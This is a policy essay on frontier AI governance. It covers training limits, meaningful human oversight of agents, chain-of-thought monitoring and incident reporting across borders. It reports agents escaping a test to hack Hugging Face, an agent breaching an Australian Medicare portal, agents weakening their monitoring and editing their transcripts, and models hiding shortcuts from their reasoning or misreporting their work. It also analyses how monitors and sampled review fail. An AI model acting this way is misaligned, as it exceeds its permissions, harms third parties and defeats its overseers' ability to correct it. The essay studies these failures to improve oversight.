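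Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. He thinks this carries a greater risk of misalignment, because a model that learns from rewards can learn to satisfy a badly designed reward instead of doing what people wanted. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Of the three objections, this one should worry OpenAI most, because the limit could make models less safe at any given level of ability.

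### Would several measures work better?

Kaplan proposes tracking three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures for models that nobody else can examine. The two companies' proposals are closer than they appear, because Pachocki had already suggested limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", though he didn't specify the others.

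A capability score would address most of the first objection, because it would have flagged o3. It would also make gaming harder, because a developer that deliberately worsened its model's perplexity would still have to explain a high capability score. But capability scores have weaknesses too, including models that deliberately underperform, and a developer could try to make a model look weaker on both measures. Limiting the final model's score would make the shift toward reinforcement learning less attractive but would not eliminate it, because a developer could still reach the permitted score by whichever route was cheapest. Only the panel's test for the ability to evade monitors bears directly on whether that route was safe.

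With several measures, someone also has to decide what happens when a model crosses some limits but not others. Suppose the limits were 0.88 on log-perplexity and 145 on the capability score (both invented). GPT-4.5 would cross only the first, and o3 only the second. Both models would have to wait if crossing either limit were enough to stop a developer, but neither would if a model had to cross both. Companies that agreed on every measurement could still disagree about that rule, and it would matter more than most of the technical details.

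Whichever measures are chosen, a limit leads to what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. While companies wait at the limit, their researchers keep finding better training methods that the companies don't yet use. If the limit is then relaxed, or a company breaks it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it, and so could those of a rival that stole the methods. One remedy is to restrict research on training methods too, but that would be much harder to check than a finished model's score. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the extra time is useful unless the later jump does more harm than the delay did good.

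### Why developers want common limits

OpenAI argues that cautious developers need shared rules so that they are not left behind. The argument has several steps:

1. A developer that holds back alone loses ground to rivals that don't.
2. The loss is large enough that developers will hold back less than they should.
3. If every developer stops at the same limit, none of them loses ground by stopping.
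4. Developers should therefore agree on common limits.

OpenAI's record is the best evidence on the first two steps. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused some training in August and moved resources to safety. Anthropic saw no need to pause at that time, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI paused again in September, stopping the training and testing of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* links this pause to a model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, three days before Altman's Security Council briefing. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

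OpenAI has not said how far the pauses set it back. By November its newest model was roughly level with Anthropic's on the Epoch index, so any ground it lost was too small to show there. Both pauses were short, and both followed security failures that OpenAI had to fix anyway. They show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks, but they are much weaker evidence that one could stop for a year at a limit, with no failure to fix and its rivals still developing their models.

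Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to work that included alignment. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The two strongest American developers have thus held back without an agreement, though for weeks rather than months.

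Whether common limits would remove the disadvantage of waiting, as assumed in the third step, depends partly on what the developers want. Developers who would most like to race ahead while the others wait have a reason to cheat even when they trust each other, so the agreement needs penalties. Those who would prefer that everyone waited, and race only out of fear, need only proof that the others have stopped. Altman and Brockman's statement that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control puts OpenAI in the second group, though its investors may feel differently.

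Developers outside the agreement are a harder problem. If the best outside developer were a year behind and kept up its pace, the members could stay at the limit for about a year before it caught up, or less if it stole methods they had not yet used. A limit among a few American companies could therefore give them time to improve safeguards, but a lasting limit would have to include Chinese developers and anyone else able to train a frontier model.

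Competition law could also prevent such a limit, because companies that agree to hold back a product may be forming a cartel. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Unlike that agreement, which made cars dirtier, a limit on AI would aim to improve safety, but that may not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

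Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as each developer independently adopting the same limit. This would carry less legal risk than an agreement, but no developer could count on the others to keep the limit. Altman has pointed to a White House accord in which the companies agreed to establish safety standards, but such an accord doesn't by itself exempt anyone from antitrust law. Even a voluntary scheme among companies may therefore need help from Congress, which could write the limit into law or exempt agreements that meet certain conditions.

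Yoshua Bengio, who also briefed the Security Council, replies that the race between companies is a choice. A company that chooses to stop may still lose customers and staff, so his reply doesn't refute the first step of the argument. But it does count against the second, because those losses don't force a company to keep racing. The companies that complain of the race also set its pace and lobby the governments that could change its rules.

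Altman and Brockman's own commitment supports Bengio here. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and they did not make this conditional on its rivals agreeing. Common limits would make it easier for OpenAI to move slowly toward superintelligence, but if the company means what it wrote, it would have to stop before losing control even if every other developer carried on.

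## What meaningful human oversight requires

Altman and Brockman say they would stop before people lost control, but OpenAI's leaders use "control" for two things. One is oversight of a system in use, such as an agent that a supervisor can correct or shut down. The other is people's say over the course of AI development, including how capable AI becomes and who benefits. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* uses the narrower sense when it promises that powerful systems will remain "subject to human control". Altman used the broader one in August when he told a podcaster that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

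People can control individual AI systems without controlling the course of AI development, and vice versa. Even if every company supervised its own systems perfectly, competition could push them all to build faster than voters wanted. Conversely, a parliament might decide, after a long public debate, to let AI run the traffic lights with nobody watching. Engineers can test whether people control a particular system, but control over the course of development depends on laws, elections and agreements between countries, so no product test can show that a society has it.

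### Four ways to oversee an agent

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to install software updates on its computers. Staff could oversee it in four ways:

- They could approve each action. The agent proposes an update and waits until a technician agrees.
- They could supervise it with the power to intervene. The agent works on its own while a technician watches and can stop it.
- They could review its work afterwards. The agent works overnight, and a technician reads the log in the morning.
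- They could set goals and limits in advance. A manager decides that the agent may update office computers but never the machines that keep patients alive, and its access settings block everything else.

Engineers often describe the person who approves each action as "in the loop" and the one who watches as "on the loop". The best method depends mostly on how fast the agent works and whether staff can undo its mistakes. A morning review is soon enough to deal with a printer that failed overnight, but not a ventilator. Limits work at any speed, but they only cover dangers that somebody foresaw. A sensible hospital would set limits on everything, require approval for the few actions that nobody can reverse, and review some of the rest.

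### From autonomous weapons to a general account

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention after launch. Article 36, a British campaign group, used it to mean that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and remain morally responsible for them. The idea won wide support, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to develop one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

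They argue that putting a person in the loop is not enough. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack but has no information for judging whether to attack. Even someone with real influence over a weapon may misunderstand what it can do.

Scholars disagreed about whether a person had to approve each attack shortly before it happened. Roorda thought commanders could keep control by following proper targeting procedures when they decided where to deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that a person can control an outcome from a distance and in advance, but they doubted that existing procedures were enough, because a commander might be unable to judge how a complicated weapon would behave. They proposed two conditions that a system must meet.

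The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It also requires that the system would have acted differently if the reasons or facts had been different. A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed this condition. It gave the right answers, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

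The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. Nobody meets the condition if a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

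The two conditions are adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. Someone with a severe phobia may see a good reason to go outside and still be unable to act on it, which resembles a failure of tracking. Someone who has been brainwashed acts on reasons that are not their own, which resembles a failure of tracing.

A system can meet both conditions and still cause terrible harm. A commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why the commander is to blame. A standard for human oversight therefore can't replace a standard for acceptable risk.

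The tracking condition is hard for frontier AI to meet. A model that behaves well only when there are signs that it is being tested is responding to those signs, much as the wolf program responded to the snow. To check for this, testers would have to vary the situation, including any signs that the model is being watched. The tracing condition could fail in an ordinary business deal if the developer's researchers know a model's flaws but assume that customers will catch its mistakes, while the customers assume that the developer has dealt with the flaws.

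### What European law asks of the overseer

The EU's AI Act turns human oversight into a list of design requirements. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

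- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "safe state" matter because cutting the power can be dangerous. If someone halts an agent halfway through moving patient records, the records may end up unreadable in both places.

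The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the EU or a member state can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to someone losing their freedom.

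Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together the two articles cover most of what an overseer needs, but neither specifies how much time the overseer should have. Article 14 also concerns what the design enables people to do, so a provider could comply by supplying an excellent control panel even if a tired employee never looked at it. A system that an AI company uses only for its own research would probably fall outside Article 14, although it may be the system that most needs oversight.

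### Five things an auditor could test

Putting the philosophical account and the European rules together gives five requirements, each of which an auditor could test:

1. **Information.** The overseer can see what the system did and enough of the reasons for it. The auditor plants faults in the records and counts how many the overseer finds.
2. **Competence.** The overseer can recognise a bad action. The auditor gives the overseer cases with known answers and leaves out the system's recommendation.
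3. **Time.** The overseer can reach a judgement before the harm becomes irreversible. The auditor compares the time spent on each decision with the time an unhurried expert takes.
4. **Authority.** The overseer can refuse without permission from whoever wants the work done. The auditor looks up the last few refusals and finds out what happened to the work and to the people who refused.
5. **A stop that works.** The auditor orders a halt without warning and measures how long it takes until every copy of the system has stopped safely.

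An overseer needs the skill to recognise dangerous actions, the time to examine them and the authority to stop them, and a weakness in one limits the value of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer recognises 90% of the dangerous actions she examines, has time to examine half of them, and is overruled by her manager on one objection in five. She then prevents 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 of the dangerous actions, or 36%. Training her to recognise every dangerous action she examines would raise this only to 40%, while giving her time to examine them all would raise it to 72%. A company that invests only in training may therefore improve its oversight very little.

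### The clerk who approves everything

A benefits clerk who has the file, the training and the authority to refuse might still approve every recommendation an AI system makes over a year. Her record alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, because if the system is nearly always right, a careful clerk would approve nearly everything too. An auditor could test whether she checks the recommendations by adding some claims with wrong ones.

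Experiments on automation bias suggest that she would miss many of them. In a well-known 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid that told them when to respond. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without one. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they had been told that the gauges were always right.

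Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experts. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced did about as well when the suggestion was correct (80%) but much worse when it was wrong (20%).

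Both studies were simulations, and people may take more care when a real patient or aircraft is at stake. But a clerk who does the job for years may take less care than someone in a short laboratory session.

The AI Act's two remedies for automation bias, making people aware of it and having a second person check, may do less than lawmakers hoped. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Separate checks, which the Act requires, are wiser than a joint one, because two people checking together can each rely on the other as well as on the machine.

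Better AI could make the problem worse. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people trust accurate systems more and therefore catch fewer of their failures, which makes more capable systems harder to supervise. The clerk would also get less practice. If she handles 100 claims a day and the system errs once in 1,000, she sees one error every two working weeks. Airport baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb, so airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures. An AI standard could require similar tests, which would keep overseers alert and measure how many errors they catch.

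A clerk who misses half of an accurate system's errors may still make fewer wrong decisions than she would without the system. But in that case the system's accuracy is protecting the claimants, and the office should not describe her signature as a safeguard.

### Keeping up with a fleet of agents

A person overseeing AI agents may not have time even to read everything they do. In one recent security incident, agents took about 17,600 actions in five days. At 30 seconds per action, one person would need about 147 hours to review them, which is 27 more than there are in five days. Four people working eight-hour days could just about keep up, but they would not see what the agents did in the evening until the next morning.

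Thirty seconds is also a crude average, since it is plenty of time to review a command that lists the files in a folder but far too little for a new program of several hundred lines. Reviewing every action becomes unworkable with a larger fleet. If 500 agents each took one action a minute, 250 people would have to be reading around the clock.

Reading a sample of actions takes less work than reading them all, but it can miss short attacks. If reviewers read a random tenth, they have a 96% chance of seeing at least one step of a 30-action attack, but only a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) if the attack takes five actions. They would also have to recognise that step out of context, perhaps after the damage was done.

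The usual answer is to have another AI system monitor every action and flag what looks suspicious. If it flagged 1% of the 17,600 actions, people could spend five minutes on each, ten times as long as before, and still finish in under 15 hours, a tenth of the original time. But they would depend on the monitor, and the flight experiment suggests that people are bad at noticing what an automated aid fails to flag. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the actions the monitor let through.

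Limits set in advance save the most time. A developer can block the fleet from reaching outside networks and require a person's approval for every irreversible action, so that nothing irreversible happens if the person is slow to respond. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it drives in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

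A working stop button is harder to build for a fleet of AI agents than for one machine. An agent may have started other programs, handed work to other agents or copied itself to another computer, and a button that pauses only the first agent would leave the rest running. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. The people in charge of an agent should therefore ensure that it cannot tamper with its stop button or its monitor.

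### Whether written reasoning stays informative

Under its proposals, OpenAI would tie its first capability limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. Much of that monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra covers its chains of thought, according to Lehane.

This text can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the July breach of Hugging Face. The company estimates that its current monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. OpenAI was judging its own system in hindsight, but if the estimate is roughly right, someone would have had ample time to stop the agents.

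A model can also tamper with the record. METR, which investigated the breach with the research group Redwood Research, found that the agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a grader would read them. According to Henry, METR concluded that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. Developers can prevent this by storing transcripts where no agent can write to them.

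Keeping the reasoning itself honest is harder. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a Google post, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, which on its own would have looked like a success, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

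The model learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning because training had rewarded it for doing so. A monitor that read the reasoning would have reported a large improvement while missing many of the remaining shortcuts. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. One training run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but the danger is serious enough that a common standard should require developers to disclose any training pressure on a model's reasoning, including accidental pressure.

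Some bad behaviour never shows up in a model's reasoning. *Why do models task game*, a study on the AI Alignment Forum that mainly examined the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, looked at models that misreport their own work. Their reasoning often contained no plan to deceive. A typical example was "Let me summarize what I've done", followed by a false summary. The study leaves open whether this reflects deceptive intent or a bad habit, but a monitor that searches for signs of a plan would miss it either way. To catch it, the monitor would have to compare the summary with the log of what the model did.

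Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal computations, which would not depend on what it writes. Henry favours this approach but notes that Google DeepMind's own specialists said in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long chains of thought and complex tasks. For now, written reasoning is probably the best view overseers have, but they should treat a transcript that shows no misbehaviour as weak evidence of good behaviour.

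### The researcher whose work nobody can fully follow

Oversight is hardest in the case OpenAI most wants to create. Lehane says the company wants AI systems to carry out research under human supervision, both to improve its models and to keep them aligned. Suppose such a system proposes a change to the training of the next model and reports that the change makes the model more honest. Its analysis runs to hundreds of pages and uses methods its supervisors have never seen. They have the authority to reject the proposal and can switch the system off at any time, but they lack the information and competence to judge the proposal, and more time may not help them.

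Human overseers can check some of an automated researcher's work without following all of it. They can time a program to see whether the system made it faster. If the system writes a mathematical proof in a suitable form, a computer can check it line by line. Overseers can also have a separate team repeat an experiment, or test a new model on questions the automated researcher never saw.

These methods are least useful for alignment research. A claim that a model is honest covers situations that nobody has tested, including ones in which lying would benefit the model and nobody would find out. Supervisors who can't follow the argument for such a claim have to rely on the system that made it, or on another AI system that may make the same mistakes. So human supervision is weakest in the kind of automated research that Lehane hopes will make later models safer.

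Under the tracing condition, a company does not have meaningful control of a change if no person is in a position to understand what it could do, however many people signed the form. The company could slow the research to a pace that people can follow, or let the system act only on results that people can confirm independently. Both options take time, and a company in a race will be tempted to skip them. A standard could at least require developers to record which decisions about a new model no person understood well enough to defend.

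### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

All of this assumes that people should keep the final say. In November 2026, leading figures in the AI industry publicly debated how much authority people should keep. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe.

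The argument for handing decisions over to AI is that it may get better results. If self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, then insisting on human drivers means more people die. The same would be true wherever AI can be shown to cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can. Mills cites a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from people. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

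Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Critics also worry that each sensible delegation makes the next one easier, until people have little left to decide.

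Amodei replied the day the report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the idea to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Anthropic said that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

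His distinction is sound in extreme cases but unclear in those between. An AI system that decides one benefits claim is completing a task, but if it decides every claim in the country and nobody can explain its decisions, it is doing part of the work of government. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues that competition will push people towards this outcome even if nobody chooses it, because companies will remove people from decision-making as soon as they no longer contribute to it. This is the strongest argument against relying on task-by-task judgements, since a series of reasonable steps could still lead to a result that nobody wanted.

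The self-driving car is also an unusually easy case. Almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, anyone can count them, and a government can take the cars off the road if crashes increase. None of this holds for distributing an economy's resources, where people disagree about the goal and might be unable to take the power back. It seems right to delegate decisions when people agree on the goal, can measure the results independently and can reverse the delegation, but not when any of these conditions is missing.

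Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The charge is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused training and expanded its monitoring that autumn, but it applies to any standard that requires "human oversight" without specifying how to test for it.

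Anthropic and OpenAI hold similar views on AI that builds more AI. Amodei said that developers may need to slow or stop when AI helps to create its successors without adequate human supervision, and OpenAI wants its standards to address the same danger. Both companies would be starting from a point where people don't do most of the work. Anthropic said that Claude was already writing more than 90% of the company's code in September.

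## Reporting incidents across borders

A developer can learn from its own oversight failures, but its rivals and the owners of systems its agents damage find out about those failures only if someone tells them. A standard for reporting incidents has to define what counts as an incident, whom the developer must tell and how quickly, what stays confidential, and who investigates.

The word "incident" has no settled definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors AI events and separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it has not. An entry from July, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), counts as an incident because users lost their files. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count events that could have caused harm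 as incidents. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and left without taking or changing anything, a country using the narrower definition might not report it, although other hospitals would want to know.

### What OpenAI asks for and what the laws require

The victim-notice rule that Lehane proposed in September is fairly precise about which incidents count. The model must have "materially" accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. The rule is less precise about timing, requiring only "prompt" written notice. OpenAI also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents but is still working out which ones.

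OpenAI has started with a voluntary scheme for reporting misalignment. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, came with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, whether or not anyone is harmed. That scope is sensible, but OpenAI decides what to publish and when. The company had promised the framework when it confirmed its role in an incident where agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing.

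The third request, which Altman made at the Security Council, is for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share reports.

State laws have firmer deadlines but narrower definitions. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model's parameters or loss of control if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The California law exempts the reports from public-records requests and does not require the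 developer to tell the victim or a foreign government.

The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines according to the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The German wiki doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they were active for five days. They took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the agents, then disclosed the breach in mid-July without knowing whose they were. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

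OpenAI's security team independently discovered the activity, but only a week after the company's agents breached Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI was still notifying service owners at the end of July.

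Lehane's rule would have done little for Hugging Face, which knew about the breach before OpenAI did. It could have helped the owners of the four accounts, although the agents read the contents of only two, and a company's lawyers might argue that this was not "material". California's law might not have required a report, since nobody was hurt and the deception clause fits poorly. The EU's five-day deadline probably comes closest to covering the incident, but one of the models was an internal research prototype, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release.

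A duty to report near misses might have changed more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents moving suspiciously through its network, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. An outside body might have asked why the evaluation was still running. But staff who think an alert is too minor to stop a test may also think it too minor to report, so the rule would need specific triggers, such as any agent leaving its assigned part of the network.

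### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at first dated the breach to 18 July, but documents tabled in parliament in November give the June date. The government said no personal information had been accessed. It closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

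Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from those documents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute.

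The table shows when OpenAI would have had to give notice if each deadline had applied to this breach and run from 12 August.

| Deadline | Notice due | Days sooner than the actual email |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (California, imminent danger) | 13 August | 28 |
| 72 hours (New York) | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days (California, other critical incidents) | 27 August | 14 |

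OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach. Even the strictest of these deadlines would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI didn't yet know what its agent had done. Only better monitoring could have done that. Under the American rules, the report would also have gone to a state office in Sacramento or New York, with no guarantee that anyone there would contact Canberra.

Albanese called the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop better ways to disclose such incidents. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots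 AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Britain may follow, since the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British rules.

### Early notification of a nuclear accident

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not disclose the accident to the world until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had set off radiation alarms. Five months later, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

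The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then whatever it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and the protective measures taken, and update this information as events develop. Each country names an authority and a contact point that is available around the clock.

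That last rule would have helped most in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had told an American contact point, and that office had called its Australian counterpart, the news could have reached the right people in hours instead of nine days. The AI safety institutes could take on this role with little extra effort, since Australia and the United States already belong to the same network. This arrangement would also be a practical version of the secure channels Altman asked for.

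The convention contains no penalties and gives nobody the power to investigate, so a country can stay silent about an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected harmless levels of radioactive ruthenium, which researchers traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country has ever reported the release under the convention. Other countries could at least detect the ruthenium, whereas no Australian agency noticed the agent in the Medicare portal. The best evidence of what the agent had done was in OpenAI's own records, so a reporting system for AI would depend even more on the honesty of whoever caused the incident.

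Alongside the convention, countries use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to explain to the public how serious an event is. The scale runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each step is roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Events with no safety significance are rated 0. Assessors consider harm to people and the environment, the loss of barriers and control inside the plant, and how far the layers of protection failed. An event that hurts nobody can still reach level 3 if almost no protection remained to prevent an accident.

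An AI scale built this way would suit the Medicare breach, which a scale based only on harm would rank near the bottom. The breach did little damage, but it showed that an agent given an ordinary research task could break into a government's computers unnoticed. Albanese made the same distinction when he called the direct implications minor but the incident serious.

Severity ratings are too slow and too political to decide when to notify. Each country rates its own events, and Japan rated the Fukushima accident at 4 in the first days, 5 after a week and 7 after a month. The convention's duty to notify doesn't depend on the rating. OpenAI's common severity levels should likewise be used to compare incidents afterwards, and a simple trigger, such as unauthorised access to a foreign system, should start the notification period.

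### Investigating without blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating why an aviation incident happened. Under the annex, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts can still do that in separate proceedings.

The country where an aircraft accident happens leads the investigation and notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built and where its operator is based. Each of those countries may send a representative, who can bring advisers from the manufacturer or airline. The investigators should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if they can. Cockpit recordings and witness statements stay out of other proceedings unless an authority decides that the benefit of disclosing them outweighs the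 possible harm to future investigations. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, Indonesian investigators led the work, Americans joined because Boeing is an American company, and the preliminary report came out within a month.

In the Medicare case, Australia would have led the investigation, with an American representative and OpenAI's engineers as advisers. A preliminary report would have been due by about 10 October. Instead, government agencies carried out a rapid review and released 18 recommendations on 10 November without the findings, which Albanese suggested were withheld for national security reasons. Albanese had also said an inquiry into the breach would examine whether OpenAI could be charged with a crime, and a company that could be prosecuted has good reason to let its lawyers answer investigators' questions.

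After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI investigated itself with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research carried out a separate assessment. This work made much more information public than the Australian review did. But the outsiders worked on terms that OpenAI had agreed to, whereas an air accident investigator doesn't need the airline's permission.

Investigators would also need the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that these include an agent's tool use and chain of thought, which together serve roughly as a flight recorder. The developer owns these records and could delete them, so a standard should require developers to keep them for a fixed period. It should also require developers to preserve any model involved in an incident so that investigators can test it.

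Some details have to stay secret for a while, because a full account of a breach shows others how to repeat it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lets the company publish a flaw in someone else's software in some cases, such as when the vendor agrees, when there is credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or when the vendor has failed to act diligently. Reporting under an incident standard could follow the same order: the victim would get the full account immediately, governments would get enough detail to warn others, and the public would get the technical details after the repair.

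### Do reporting duties discourage looking?

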